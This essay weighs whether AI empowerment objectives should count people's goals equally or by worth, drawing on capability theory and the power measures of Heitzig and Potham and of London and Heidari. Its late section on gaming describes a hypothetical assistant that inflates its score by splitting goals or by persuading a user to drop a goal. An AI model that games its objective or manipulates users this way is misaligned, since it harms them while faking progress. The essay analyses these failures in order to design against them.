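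Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this other kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They searched for signs that users risked forming a distorted picture of reality, making value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. A company could use the other method to check whether people get what they want, and this one to check how they came to want it.

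Both floors also apply only over a fixed number of steps, with the person having a single goal throughout and everyone able to see the complete state of the world. A woman who wants never to move into a care home can't achieve this in any one conversation, and someone reading the log can at most confirm that nothing in the conversation put her there.

### Relevant goals and valuable goals

The useless switches are good evidence against maximising empowerment, but they don't show that an assistant has to rank people's goals. If the list of goals includes the four rooms but not the lamps, individual power favours the doors while counting every room equally, so nobody has to decide whether the kitchen is worth more than the study. For the lift, it is enough to check whether people reach the goal they were pursuing.

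Leaving something off the list amounts to giving it a worth weight of zero, while everything on the list has a weight of one. But deciding what to leave off is much easier than making a full ranking. People who disagree about whether music matters more than sport could still agree that the positions of dust particles don't matter at all.

Cases in which all the options are relevant are harder. Suppose the robot can open either the four rooms or five store cupboards, and all nine are on the list because people sometimes need something from a cupboard. If each goal is equally likely, every measure is higher with the cupboards and the inequalities hold, even though the woman then can't get into her kitchen. Individual power is 2.32 bits with the cupboards and 2 bits with the rooms, goal revelation is 2.28 bits against 1.88, and empowerment over three steps is 4 bits against 3.70.

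Myers and colleagues give a more serious example in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. A family that has a child has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stop people having children. Removing irrelevant goals doesn't help, because the family might want to go to any of those places. Designers could forbid the assistant to interfere in such decisions, which would protect the family without weighting any goals. But if the assistant has to compare the options itself, counting goals equally gives having a child no more weight than visiting any one of dozens of beaches.

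## Who would decide which options are worth more?

If an assistant has to weigh having a child against visiting dozens of beaches, somebody has to tell it that the first matters more. A philosopher could do so by argument, the public could by debate, or the assistant could learn the answer from the person it serves. Capability theorists have spent decades on the first two, while many AI researchers have preferred the third.

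### A list of ten capabilities

Nussbaum argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that we can use capabilities to work out what justice requires only if we specify a definite set of them as the most important to protect. A just society has to limit some freedoms, such as the freedom to express racist views, and we can't work out which ones just by valuing freedom in general. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) point out that a person might be able to become a hitman, but making this easier does nothing for human flourishing. An assistant that counted all goals equally would treat becoming a hitman as one more option.

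Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full, are roughly these:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: good health, food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using them with the help of an education, and with freedom of expression and religion.
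5. Emotions: loving people, grieving for them, and living without overwhelming fear.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and reflecting on it.
7. Affiliation: living with others, as their equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, owning property and seeking work on equal terms.

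Nussbaum holds that everyone is entitled to each of these capabilities up to a threshold. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes them as entitlements "without which no society can lay claim to basic justice". She grounds them in human dignity. A society that respects a person's dignity ensures that she can get enough to eat and lets her fast if she chooses.

Nussbaum also considers the ten capabilities incommensurable, so no amount of one makes up for a shortage of another. A government can't offset bad hospitals with excellent playgrounds. She therefore gives them no relative weights, although practical reason and affiliation have a special role because they are involved in all the others. No country yet meets the thresholds for all ten, and Nussbaum leaves open what justice requires beyond them.

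The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains Nussbaum's two arguments for her list. The main one is that the list fits our firmest moral intuitions, such as that rape damages a person's dignity. The other is that people would agree to the list if their desires were informed. She gives this second argument only a supporting role because many people's desires are not informed. It is also partly circular, because she counts desires as informed only if they come from treating people with dignity. Someone who doubts that her list captures dignity therefore has little reason to accept her test of informed desire.

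Some critics found it suspicious that after years of discussions across cultures, particularly in India, Nussbaum's list looked much as it had at the start. Others thought it reflected the values of a typical American liberal. Nussbaum replies that justifying the list is a philosopher's job, but each society decides whether to adopt it and should debate both the list and the thresholds. She keeps the items vague so that, for example, Germany and the United States can set different limits on free speech.

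### Public reasoning

Sen refuses to endorse what he calls "one pre-determined canonical list" of capabilities. He has used lists for particular purposes, but he objects to theorists choosing one for everybody without public discussion. He thinks this ignores both democracy and the values people may come to have.

People disagree about which options are worth more, but Sen thinks they can still agree on a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which four groups value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health, so they can make this choice without settling which group is right.

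If a policy adds more than five units of literacy for each unit of health it takes away, all four groups will consider it an improvement. If it adds fewer than two, they will all consider it a mistake. Between two and five they disagree, and Sen would accept that the ranking is incomplete. An assistant could act on its own when every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer, and otherwise ask the person.

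Sen also expects people to agree fairly easily on a few urgent needs, such as minimal levels of health, nutrition, education and shelter. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has never explained in detail how the public should choose or weight other capabilities. This is a serious gap for an assistant with users in a hundred countries, because they have no shared parliament or press through which to debate and settle the question.

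The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has proposed rules for drawing up a list of capabilities. Anyone who makes such a list should write it down, justify the method, and make it as abstract or specific as its purpose requires. They should start with an ideal list and only then cut it down to what is feasible. The list should include everything important, without items that reduce to others. Starting with an ideal list would be especially useful in software, because a designer who began with what her sensors could detect might never notice what she had left out.

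Sabina Alkire, who works on poverty and development, divides the task between philosophers and the people affected. The philosophers keep asking why people do what they do until they reach reasons that need no further justification. This produces seven broad categories: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Members of a community then discuss what they need and how much each thing matters to them, and a facilitator uses the categories to check that they haven't forgotten anything. When Alkire tried this with development projects in Pakistan, she found that besides material things, even very poor people valued religion and social participation, which an outside planner might have given no weight.

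Such procedures are more legitimate than a designer's guess, but they produce weights for a group, and an assistant usually serves one person. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) compares a writer who wants long, quiet hours at a computer with someone who works only for the money and cares most about camping and fishing, and weights halfway between theirs would suit neither of them.

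### The person's own preferences

In an assistance game, the AI system learns the weights from the person it is helping. The best argument for this is that the writer and the camper each know more about their own lives than a philosopher or a committee does, and they have to live with the result.

Heitzig and Potham object that this approach assumes people have a stable utility function that an AI system could identify. People's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit many different goals. As a compromise, they propose a robot that starts with equal weights and adjusts them as it learns about the person. A robot that learns slowly and forgets quickly mostly empowers her, while one that learns quickly and forgets slowly behaves more like an ordinary assistant.

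The weights in this compromise reflect how likely someone is to pursue a goal, not how much the goal matters. A woman might change her phone's wallpaper every week and call an ambulance once in her life. An assistant that went by probability alone would protect her choice of wallpaper first. A learned reward can in principle include how strongly she wants each thing, but her everyday behaviour provides little evidence of this because she never has to choose between them.

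A deeper problem is that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Sen describes beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who come to terms with their situation because they have to. Some people who are very ill sincerely say their health is fine. An assistant that learned from them would conclude they needed little help. More data wouldn't correct this, because the assistant might be right about what they now want.

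The assistant could also make the adaptation worse. Suppose a woman's family has never let her travel alone, so she never looks up train times. Her assistant infers that trains don't interest her and stops mentioning them, which gives her even less reason to think about going anywhere. Some economists have suggested weighting each capability by how much it adds to people's satisfaction with life, but this has the same weakness, since satisfaction adapts too.

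One response is to ask what people have *reason* to value, as Sen does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three interpretations of his phrase:

1. what someone has in fact concluded is valuable after thinking about it
2. what she would value if she went through a proper process of reflection or public debate
3. what really is valuable, whether or not she values it.

The woman who never travels might not have reached a conclusion about trains. On the second interpretation, her assistant would have to predict what she would think after a discussion that never took place. On the third, her own opinion isn't needed. Adaptation matters less with each interpretation on the list, but somebody else decides more for her.

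### Is this paternalism?

Rawls thought that judging people by the lives they have reason to value would impose a particular view of the good life on everyone, whereas primary goods leave people free to decide how to use them. Sen replied that equal shares of goods aren't neutral either, since some people can do less with them.

Sen and Nussbaum also reply that they want to protect capabilities, which nobody has to use. Protecting the freedom to play, for example, doesn't force anyone to play. The exceptions are people who can't choose for themselves, such as infants and people with advanced dementia. For them, we have to secure the functioning itself, for example by making sure they eat.

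This reply works when protecting an option takes nothing away from the person. But an assistant has limited time and attention. If it spends the morning keeping all ten capabilities open for a writer who cares about two of them, it can't spend that time helping with her book. The reply is therefore most convincing when the list is short and the thresholds are low.

Who proposes the list also matters. Defenders of Nussbaum say that a philosopher can offer a list as one citizen among others, not as a philosopher-king. A company that builds a list into an assistant for millions of people is closer to a philosopher-king, unless those people or their governments can change the list.

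### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari try to combine guaranteed minimums with each person's own values. They start from Sen's formalism, in which *Q* is the set of lives open to a person and each life *b* is a list of functionings, and add several things:

- *r(b)* is a list of numbers showing how much access life *b* gives her to each fundamental capability. With Nussbaum's list there would be ten numbers.
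- *θ* is the list of minimum levels.
- *Q\* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }* is her real freedom, the set of available lives that meet every minimum.
- *v(b)* is a list of numbers showing how well life *b* serves each of her considered goals, such as her career and her family.
- *M* is the set of available lives that no other available life beats. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. London and Heidari call these her maximal life plans.

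Suppose a lawyer could lead three different lives:

| Life | Career | Family | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Very long hours at a large firm | 3 | 1 | No, because of her health |
| Part-time work at a good firm | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Part-time work at a worse firm | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Her real freedom consists of the two part-time lives. Her maximal life plans are the first two, because neither beats the other. The third is no better than the second for either goal.

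London and Heidari set two conditions for an AI system's effects on her to be permissible. The system must leave her at least one life that meets every minimum. For each of her maximal life plans, it must also leave her a life that is at least as good as that plan for each of her goals. An assistant may therefore let the job at the worse firm disappear, but it may not block either of the others, so it may not stop her from working very long hours just because they would push her health below the minimum.

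The second condition also gives a clear answer about having children, without anyone having to weigh children against beaches. If a couple's considered plan is to raise a family, an assistant that made this impossible would wrong them, no matter how many beaches it gave them access to.

#### Benefit and assistance

In their model, London and Heidari distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives its owner something new to do, but for most people it has no effect on basic capabilities or life plans. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit and reserve "assistance" for systems that improve a person's real freedom or maximal life plans. Software that finds people in collapsed buildings improves their real freedom, and a meal planner might improve the maximal life plans of someone in early cognitive decline who loves to cook for guests.

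Their formula for the second kind of assistance is stricter than their explanation of it. They say that adding a new way to pursue the lawyer's life plan counts as assistance, but the formula requires the new life to beat one of her existing maximal plans. Suppose an assistant finds her a job that rates 2 for career and 2 for family. Because (2, 2) beats neither (3, 1) nor (1, 3), the formula doesn't count finding her this balanced life as assistance, though many people would be grateful for it.

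#### Interference and its failures

Interfering with someone's choice can occasionally be a form of assistance too. In London and Heidari's example, a woman who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in a conversation that she steps onto the downtown train, and her friend pulls her off. They think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

1. The friend knows what she would choose if she were well informed.
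2. She is unaware of an important fact.
3. There is no time to tell her.
4. The interference doesn't burden her more than the mistake would.

Stopping the whole train would fail the fourth condition. An AI system will often fail the first, because its estimate of what someone values is likely to be wrong. Limits are safest when people set them for themselves, for example by installing software that stops them from sending messages when drunk.

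The model also distinguishes several ways of wronging people:

| Wrong | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone limits a person's options for her own good without meeting all four conditions | A son installs a monitor to keep his mother safe, though she values privacy more |
| Coercion | Someone threatens to make her worse off | Ransomware locks her files until she pays |
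| Deception | Someone controls what she knows, so that she chooses what he wants | The son hides how much the monitor records |
| Exploitation | Someone uses her for material gain | A platform profits from holding her attention, even when this harms her health |
| Domination | Someone has enough power to make her choose what he wants, whatever her own values are | The owner of a platform controls what she reads in order to build a political movement |

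London and Heidari treat domination as the general category and the others as forms of it. Exploitation is the hardest to fit into the model, because an unfair offer can add an option that the person freely accepts. They therefore include fair treatment in the capability for affiliation, so that an unfair offer pushes the person below the minimum for that capability. This works, but only because the minimum now contains a theory of fairness.

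#### What the model leaves undecided

The model needs no weights, but this means it often can't rank two improvements. If one assistant would help the lawyer's career and another would help her family life, we can't use the model to decide which would help her more. The model also depends on knowing her considered values, not just her passing desires. If her considered values have adapted to a bad situation, only the first condition protects her, and a single acceptable life is enough to satisfy that condition.

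London and Heidari offer the conditions as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not as something to program into a machine. Ratti and Graves use capabilities in a similar way, to audit medical software. An auditor would ask which central capabilities a tool affects, and then whether the conversion factors its users need are in place. Ratti and Graves also note that technology can change what a capability means, as social media has changed people's idea of friendship. A minimum for affiliation that made sense before everyone had an AI assistant might need to change afterwards.

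Other researchers want AI systems to represent people's values in more depth instead of working with lists of goals or preferences. In 2025, Ryan Lowe, Joe Edelman and many co-authors, including Heitzig, proposed "thicker models of value" for both AI systems and institutions. But in their own paper, Heitzig and Potham object to the depth of understanding that both this approach and London and Heidari's would require of a robot.

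### A weighted version of individual power

Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, but not by how much the goals are worth. The following formula, made up for this comparison, adds weights for worth to their measure to illustrate what would change.

*I = log₂ Σ w(g) × C(s, g)^ζ*

Here *w(g)* is the worth weight of goal *g*, and *C* is the attainment probability as before. If every weight is 1, the formula gives ordinary individual power.

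Suppose a woman has five goals for her phone. Two are vital, calling a doctor and talking to her daughter, and have a weight of 2 each. The other three are trivial, each to have a particular wallpaper, and have a weight of 1/3 each. The weights add up to five, so the average weight is still 1. Interface X lets her reach both vital goals with certainty but none of the trivial ones. Interface Y does the reverse.

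| | Interface X | Interface Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goals she can reach | 2 vital | 3 trivial |
| Unweighted power | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Weighted power | log₂ (2 + 2) = 2 bits | log₂ (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0 bits |

The weights reverse the ranking. A robot that maximised unweighted power would give her the wallpapers, while one that used the weights would let her call a doctor.

The exact weights don't matter much here. X wins whenever a vital goal has more than one and a half times the weight of a trivial one, so people who think the ratio should be 2 and people who think it should be 200 can agree on X. This is the kind of agreement Sen had in mind. If the list had thirty wallpapers, though, the ratio would have to be above 15, and these two groups would disagree.

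#### Which axioms fail?

The neutrality axiom fails. The woman has 1 bit of power if she can reach only the doctor, but −1.58 bits if she can reach only one wallpaper. The axiom requires these scores to be equal, because in both cases she can reach one goal out of five.

The axiom of preferring reliable options fails when goals have different weights. In the earlier example of the cinema, the sister and the clinic, the robot raised a woman's unweighted power by making the clinic harder to reach and visits to her sister more reliable. If the clinic has a weight of 2 and the other goals have weights of 1/2, the same change reduces her power from 0.40 to 0.29 bits. The axiom still holds between goals with equal weights.

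The other five axioms still hold if the weights are positive and don't change when we add a goal. The last, which lets us add up someone's power over unconnected parts of their life, also requires the weight of a combined goal to be the product of the separate goals' weights.

One of the surviving axioms is questionable because it makes each goal's contribution independent of the others. If you have no food, most of your other capabilities are worth very little. A weighted sum can reflect this only if the goal family includes combinations, such as being both well fed and able to study.

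Listing a goal twice in the unweighted formula has the same effect as giving it a weight of 2, so a designer who writes an uneven list sets weights without having to defend them.

Weights also affect how a robot treats different people. Heitzig and Potham's robot favours those with little power. If a woman doubled all her weights because everything mattered a great deal to her, she would appear to have 1 bit more power, and the robot would do less for her. Requiring everyone's weights to have the same average would prevent this, but would also assume that everyone's goals matter equally overall.

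### Weights or thresholds?

With any finite weights, enough trivial goals outweigh a vital one. In the phone example, thirteen wallpapers would give the woman 2.12 bits, more than the 2 bits she gets from being able to reach both her doctor and her daughter. Giving the vital goals more weight would only increase the number of wallpapers needed to outweigh them.

A threshold avoids this. We could require the robot to keep her chance of reaching each vital goal at 90 per cent or more, and let it maximise the number of other goals she can reach only within that limit. No number of wallpapers could then justify cutting her off from her doctor. This is close to Nussbaum's view, and people would have to agree only on a short list of vital goals and a minimum level for each, not on how much each vital goal is worth compared with other options.

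The disadvantage is that a threshold treats similar losses very differently. If her chance of reaching the doctor fell from 99 to 90 per cent, the robot could accept the loss in exchange for one more wallpaper. If it fell from 90 to 89 per cent, nothing could compensate. Weights treat the two losses more consistently.

Heitzig and Potham also consider using power as a constraint. Their robot could help its current user, perhaps by playing an assistance game, as long as it didn't expect people's total power to decline in the long run. Because the constraint covers only the total, the robot could still offset the loss of a doctor with enough extra choices of wallpaper. To prevent this, the constraint would have to specify which goals it protects.

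They warn that a constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and this is likely to affect the people who most need help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision. She can take a job that pays enough to feed her children, or stay at home and look after them properly, but she can't do both. Suppose an assistant could give her a 70 per cent chance of achieving each goal, or a 95 per cent chance of one and a 50 per cent chance of the other. If the threshold for each is 90 per cent, neither plan meets both thresholds, and the total shortfall is 40 percentage points either way. To choose between the plans, someone has to decide whether two moderate shortfalls are worse than one severe one, and which goal matters more. A designer who relies on thresholds therefore still needs weights for cases where people can't reach them all.

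## What would weighting options by worth cost?

Weights could make an AI objective harder to implement. The system might need more computing power, it would have to know more about people, and those people would have to agree on more. The extra computing is negligible, because nearly all of the computing goes into working out what a person can do, which can take an enormous amount for empowerment over a long horizon.

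### Computing empowerment exactly

When every action has one certain result, counting the reachable states is enough. With noise, as *Empowerment* (2013) explains, researchers usually rely on the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set it out roughly like this:

1. Give every sequence of actions the same probability.
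2. Work out how likely each later state then is overall.
3. For each sequence, calculate *d*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits between the states it leads to and this overall distribution. A sequence with unusual results has a high *d*.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^*d*, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average *d* hardly changes. That average is the empowerment.

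The lamp has an "on" button, an "off" button and a button that turns the lamp on or off at random. The first two each have a *d* of 1 bit and the random button has a *d* of 0, so in each round the first two become twice as likely relative to the third. The random button's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5, then 1/9, then 1/17. The estimate of empowerment rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, then 0.89, then 0.94, and soon gets very close to the true value of 1 bit.

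Stopping after the first round and assuming that people act at random would be quicker, but it can hide important options. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent acts at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit. In another of their examples, many sequences of moves end in a trap. After five steps, random behaviour gives the equivalent of 1.14 options, though the agent can still reliably choose between two. Yang and colleagues' estimate for bystanders can hide options in the same way, because it assumes that everyone moves at random after the first step.

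The full algorithm is hard to run because there are so many action sequences. Five actions over ten steps give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, sequences, and an eleventh step multiplies this by five. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) adds that the whole calculation must be repeated from scratch for every state. In Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states, the work grows with the square of the number of sequences, so with ten steps each round would need about 95 trillion comparisons per random sample.

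Most of these sequences are redundant. On an endless grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, all 9.8 million end in just 221 cells. Without noise, an algorithm can store the cells and discard the routes. With noise, two sequences that usually end in the same cell may differ in where else they could end, so the algorithm can't simply merge them.

Exact calculation is therefore practical mainly for small problems. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues could do it for 50,000 states because each had only eight actions, five outcomes and one step. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the algorithm to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a few discs on three pegs. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes how to look further ahead by keeping only the action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and building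 longer ones from them. This method could discard a sequence that contributes little to empowerment but is someone's only way to reach a hospital.

Closed-loop empowerment can be easier to calculate, even though it allows for more complicated behaviour. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion for directed information that builds up the total one step at a time, without listing whole sequences. The recursion still needs a model of the world. It also counts influence over everything that happens along the way, so an assistant that used it could still prefer seven useless switches to four doors.

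### What the cheaper estimates give up

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replace the long list of sequences with a guessing game. A neural network sees where an agent started and where it ended up, and estimates which actions it took. If the network does well, the actions must have had distinguishable effects. Writing *q* for the probability that the network assigns to the actions the agent really took,

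*I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q*

The network can learn from experience, including camera images, so nobody has to write down how the world works. But the two sides are equal only if the network's probabilities are exact. For the lamp whose switch silently fails 10 per cent of the time, a network that is 70 per cent confident when it should be 90 per cent confident gives 0.36 bits instead of 0.53.

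Such errors are unlikely to affect everyone equally. A network trained mostly on data of people climbing stairs may be poor at inferring how a wheelchair user got to the second floor, and so underestimate her influence. An assistant that maximised the estimate would then have a reason to favour options that the network handles well over options that matter to her.

Contrastive methods, such as the one by Myers and colleagues, work in complicated environments, but they measure effective empowerment instead of capacity. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises capacity at scale in settings with many continuous variables. This is a serious limitation for an assistant, because the main advantage of capacity over effective empowerment is that capacity includes options a person never uses.

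The crudest substitutes measure how spread out someone's possible futures are. Du and colleagues, for example, used the variance of a spacecraft's final position. Variance depends on how far apart the options are as well as how many there are. Suppose one woman can reach only two shops, 10 kilometres apart, while another can reach a hundred shops along one kilometre of road. The first woman's possible positions have about 300 times the variance of the second's, but she has only 1 bit of empowerment, compared with 6.64 bits for the second.

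For text, the predictability threshold that Ellis and colleagues used is even easier to compute, because it needs only existing text and a language model. They also report that, in earlier work on agents that use websites, effective empowerment was highly correlated with how well the agents did their tasks. This makes it a promising statistic for comparing agents, but it doesn't measure whether their tasks are worth doing.

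### Computing power goal by goal

Individual power can be computed without the list of sequences, because the recursion for attainment probabilities works backwards from each goal and depends only on a person's current state, not on how she got there.

On the endless grid, suppose every cell within reach is a goal. The algorithm then needs at most one calculation for each combination of goal, cell, step and action:

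| Steps | Cells within reach | Action sequences | Goal-by-goal calculations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 221 | 9.8 million | 2.4 million |
| 20 | 841 | 95 trillion | 71 million |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the goal-by-goal work by 29 and the number of sequences by nearly ten million.

The work also grows with the size of the goal family. If we count whole combinations of functionings, as Sen does, the number of goals grows exponentially, which is the kind of growth we avoided by ignoring routes. Ten functionings that a person either has or lacks make 1,024 possible goals, twenty make over a million, and thirty make over a billion.

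In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested handling large sets of goals with neural networks that take descriptions of the person and the goal as inputs, so that what a network learns about one goal can help with others. The robot would first learn how people behave, then learn to measure their power, considering only a sample of goals at a time in this second phase. They expect the first phase to work reliably but are less sure about the second, because the robot's behaviour changes people's power while the robot is still learning to measure it. Their 2026 version leaves algorithms for large worlds to a later paper.

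Adding worth weights to all this takes one multiplication per goal. On the ten-step grid, that means 221 multiplications on top of 2.4 million calculations. If every state is its own goal, Heitzig and Potham's shortcut needs even less of a change. The formula has a 1 in it for the goal of being in the current state, and we can replace this with the state's weight:

*2^I(s) = w(s) + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)*

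Weights do cause a difficulty when the robot samples goals. Suppose a family has 1,000 goals, and one of them, being able to call an ambulance, carries half of the total weight. A robot that picks 20 goals at random will miss the ambulance 98 per cent of the time and badly underestimate the harm of losing it. If the robot instead samples goals in proportion to their weights, about half of its picks will be the ambulance. Sampling this way takes almost no extra work, provided that somebody has already supplied the weights.

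### What the system has to know

All these objectives require some knowledge of what actions lead to. In a video game, an AI system can get this by having a simulated player try everything, but it can't do the same with a real person. To calculate channel capacity, the system also needs to know which actions are open to the person, but not how she would choose between them.

Calculating individual power requires a model of how a person would pursue every goal in the family, including goals she has never had. In one model Heitzig and Potham suggest, she sometimes follows her habits and otherwise tends to choose actions she thinks will work. Her choices also depend on what she expects other people to do. The robot therefore needs to know her habits, how often she follows them, how accurately she chooses and which social norms she relies on.

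Mistakes in this model can reduce a person's power. In the menu example, the robot offered 19 options because it estimated that a woman choosing between two options would be right 95 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 88 per cent, she will get what she wants from the long menu only 29 per cent of the time. Her individual power is then 0.69 bits, not the 2.40 the robot estimated. A menu of six would have given her 1.09 bits. No set of worth weights would correct this error, because the robot is wrong about what she can do.

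Weighting options also requires knowledge of what things mean to people, which Heitzig and Potham wanted their robot to do without. A robot can calculate a woman's chance of reaching state 4,817 without knowing what that state is, but to give it the right weight, the robot has to recognise that she can talk to her daughter there.

Heitzig and Potham's idea of taking the list of goals from language models seems promising, since these models are trained on text about far more human projects than a designer could think of, and the robot wouldn't need data about any one person's goals. I doubt language models would be as good a source of weights. People write a lot about restaurants and very little about being able to swallow, which most of us notice only if we lose it. A model that weighted goals by how often people mention them would rank going to restaurants above being able to swallow.

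An assistant that learns a reward function has to know the most about the individual. Ellis and colleagues point out that human feedback is expensive, that people's values may be hard to express as a reward, and that optimising them could lead to manipulation. But if the assistant learns the right reward function, it gets the goals and the weights together, so nobody has to draw up a list.

### How people have set weights in practice

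Health economists already collect weights for capabilities. One of their tools is the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that British researchers developed for evaluating health and social care. It covers five capabilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each, respondents choose one of four levels, from being unable to have it to having it in full, so there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible profiles.

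Nobody could sensibly value all 1,024 profiles, so the researchers used best–worst scaling. They showed people in Britain one profile at a time and asked which of its five features was best and which was worst. They used 413 people's answers to estimate 20 values, one for each level of each capability. A person's score is the sum of the five values that apply to them, and ranges from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

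In the survey, attachment and stability each received about 22 per cent of the total weight, and the other three capabilities about 18 per cent each. Equal weights would have been 20 per cent each, so on average the survey changed the weights very little. Weights mattered much more in the phone example, where the list mixed calling a doctor with choosing wallpapers. This suggests that much of the effect of weighting is to correct an uneven list, and that a designer who starts with a few broad goals needs weights less. The averages may still hide large differences between people.

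The survey also found that people cared more about a step up from the lowest level of a capability than about a step up to the highest. Individual power, by contrast, gives more credit for improving chances that are already good. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a level on a questionnaire isn't a probability. But if people feel the same way about their chances, the formula gives more credit to the wrong improvements, and multiplying it by a weight doesn't change that.

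The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design, simply gives health, education and income equal weights. The United Nations Development Programme scores each from 0 to 1, multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. Equal weights still imply trade-offs between the three. The health score rises linearly with life expectancy between 20 and 85 years, while the income score rises with the logarithm of income per head between $100 and $75,000.

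In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per head, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as an extra $59 of income per head. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000 per head, the equivalent is about $5,500. Hardly anyone would defend these valuations of a year of life if asked directly. They follow from the index's scales, which look like technical details. Similar details could produce tradeoffs that are just as hard to defend in an AI objective that counts all goals equally.

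### Forcing a disagreement into one number

An objective that has to produce a single score will hide people's disagreements about weights. The four groups in the earlier example value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. If a policy added 3.3 units of literacy and took away one unit of health, the first two groups would favour it and the other two would oppose it.

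A designer might average the groups' weights. On average, the groups value a unit of literacy at 0.32 units of health, so the policy gains literacy worth 1.06 units of health for every unit of health it loses, and it goes ahead. But she could equally well have asked how much literacy each group would want in return for a unit of health. Their answers are 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, which average 3.5. The policy offers only 3.3, so it now fails, even though the groups' valuations haven't changed.

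A committee that noticed this might postpone the decision, but an AI system that maximises a score will act on even the smallest difference. It may do so for millions of people before anyone notices that the difference depended on the choice of units.

A system that acted only when all four sets of weights agreed would need little extra computing, because someone's chance of reaching each goal under a given plan doesn't depend on what the goal is worth. The system could calculate the chances once and then add them up with any number of sets of weights. The main drawback is that it would often have to ask people what to do, or do nothing, and doing nothing can also harm someone.

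Capacity and equal counting also leave room for disagreement, because people would still have to agree on the states, the horizon and, for equal counting, the list of goals. People argue less about these choices than about weights, partly because fewer people realise what depends on them.

### Gaming the goals and the weights

A robot that can influence its own list of goals can raise its score without helping anyone. A woman who can attain every goal on the earlier list, which has sixteen kitchen arrangements and one goal of going outside, has 4.09 bits of individual power. If the robot starts to distinguish arrangements with the light on from those with the light off, the list grows to 33 goals and she has 5.04 bits, although her life is exactly the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are studying this kind of gaming, and a change to the robot's design that might prevent it, in a separate manuscript.

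Weights can help here if people fix them by category. If all the kitchen goals share a total weight of 1 and going outside also has a weight of 1, she has 1 bit of power however finely the robot divides up the kitchen. If she can no longer go outside, she has 0 bits, a far bigger loss than if every goal counted equally. The robot might still interpret "going outside" generously, for example by counting the balcony, but it gains nothing by adding more kitchen goals.

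Weights that the robot learns from her behaviour create a new problem. Suppose she cares equally about gardening, which she can certainly do, and singing in a choir, which she has an even chance of joining. With *ζ* = 2 and a weight of 1 for each, her power is log₂ (1 + 0.25), or 0.32 bits. The robot could raise this to 1 bit by making sure that she could join the choir. But it could also raise it to 1 bit by persuading her to forget about singing, so that gardening had a weight of 2 and the choir had none, and this might well be easier.

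I think this is the best practical argument for counting goals equally. If the list of goals is fixed, the formula doesn't include what she currently wants, so the robot can't raise its score just by changing what she wants. Fixed weights have the same advantage. The weights safest from manipulation are therefore those that adapt least to the person, which is awkward because adapting to her was the main reason for learning them.

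The robot's beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training leads to a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, of people's behaviour or of their possible goals. For example, if the model exaggerates how well people understand the robot's instructions, the robot will overestimate their power. The robot's predictions can also affect the outcome, as when an assistant expects a woman not to travel and stops mentioning trains. Heitzig and Potham suggest that asking the model counterfactual questions might help with this, and they call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

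The table compares the four kinds of objective on all three costs:

| Objective | Computation | Information | Agreement and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | Exact open-loop calculation grows exponentially with the horizon; the estimates that scale usually measure something else | What actions lead to, and which actions are open to the person | People must agree on states and horizon; irrelevant details can dominate the score |
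| Goals counted equally | Grows with the numbers of states and goals; whole combinations of functionings make the list very long | What actions lead to, a list of goals, and how the person would pursue each one | People must agree on the list; a robot can gain by splitting goals, but not just by changing what people want |
| Weighted goals | One more multiplication per goal | The same, plus what each goal means to people and how much it is worth | People must also agree on weights; fixed totals for each category prevent splitting, but learned weights reward persuasion |
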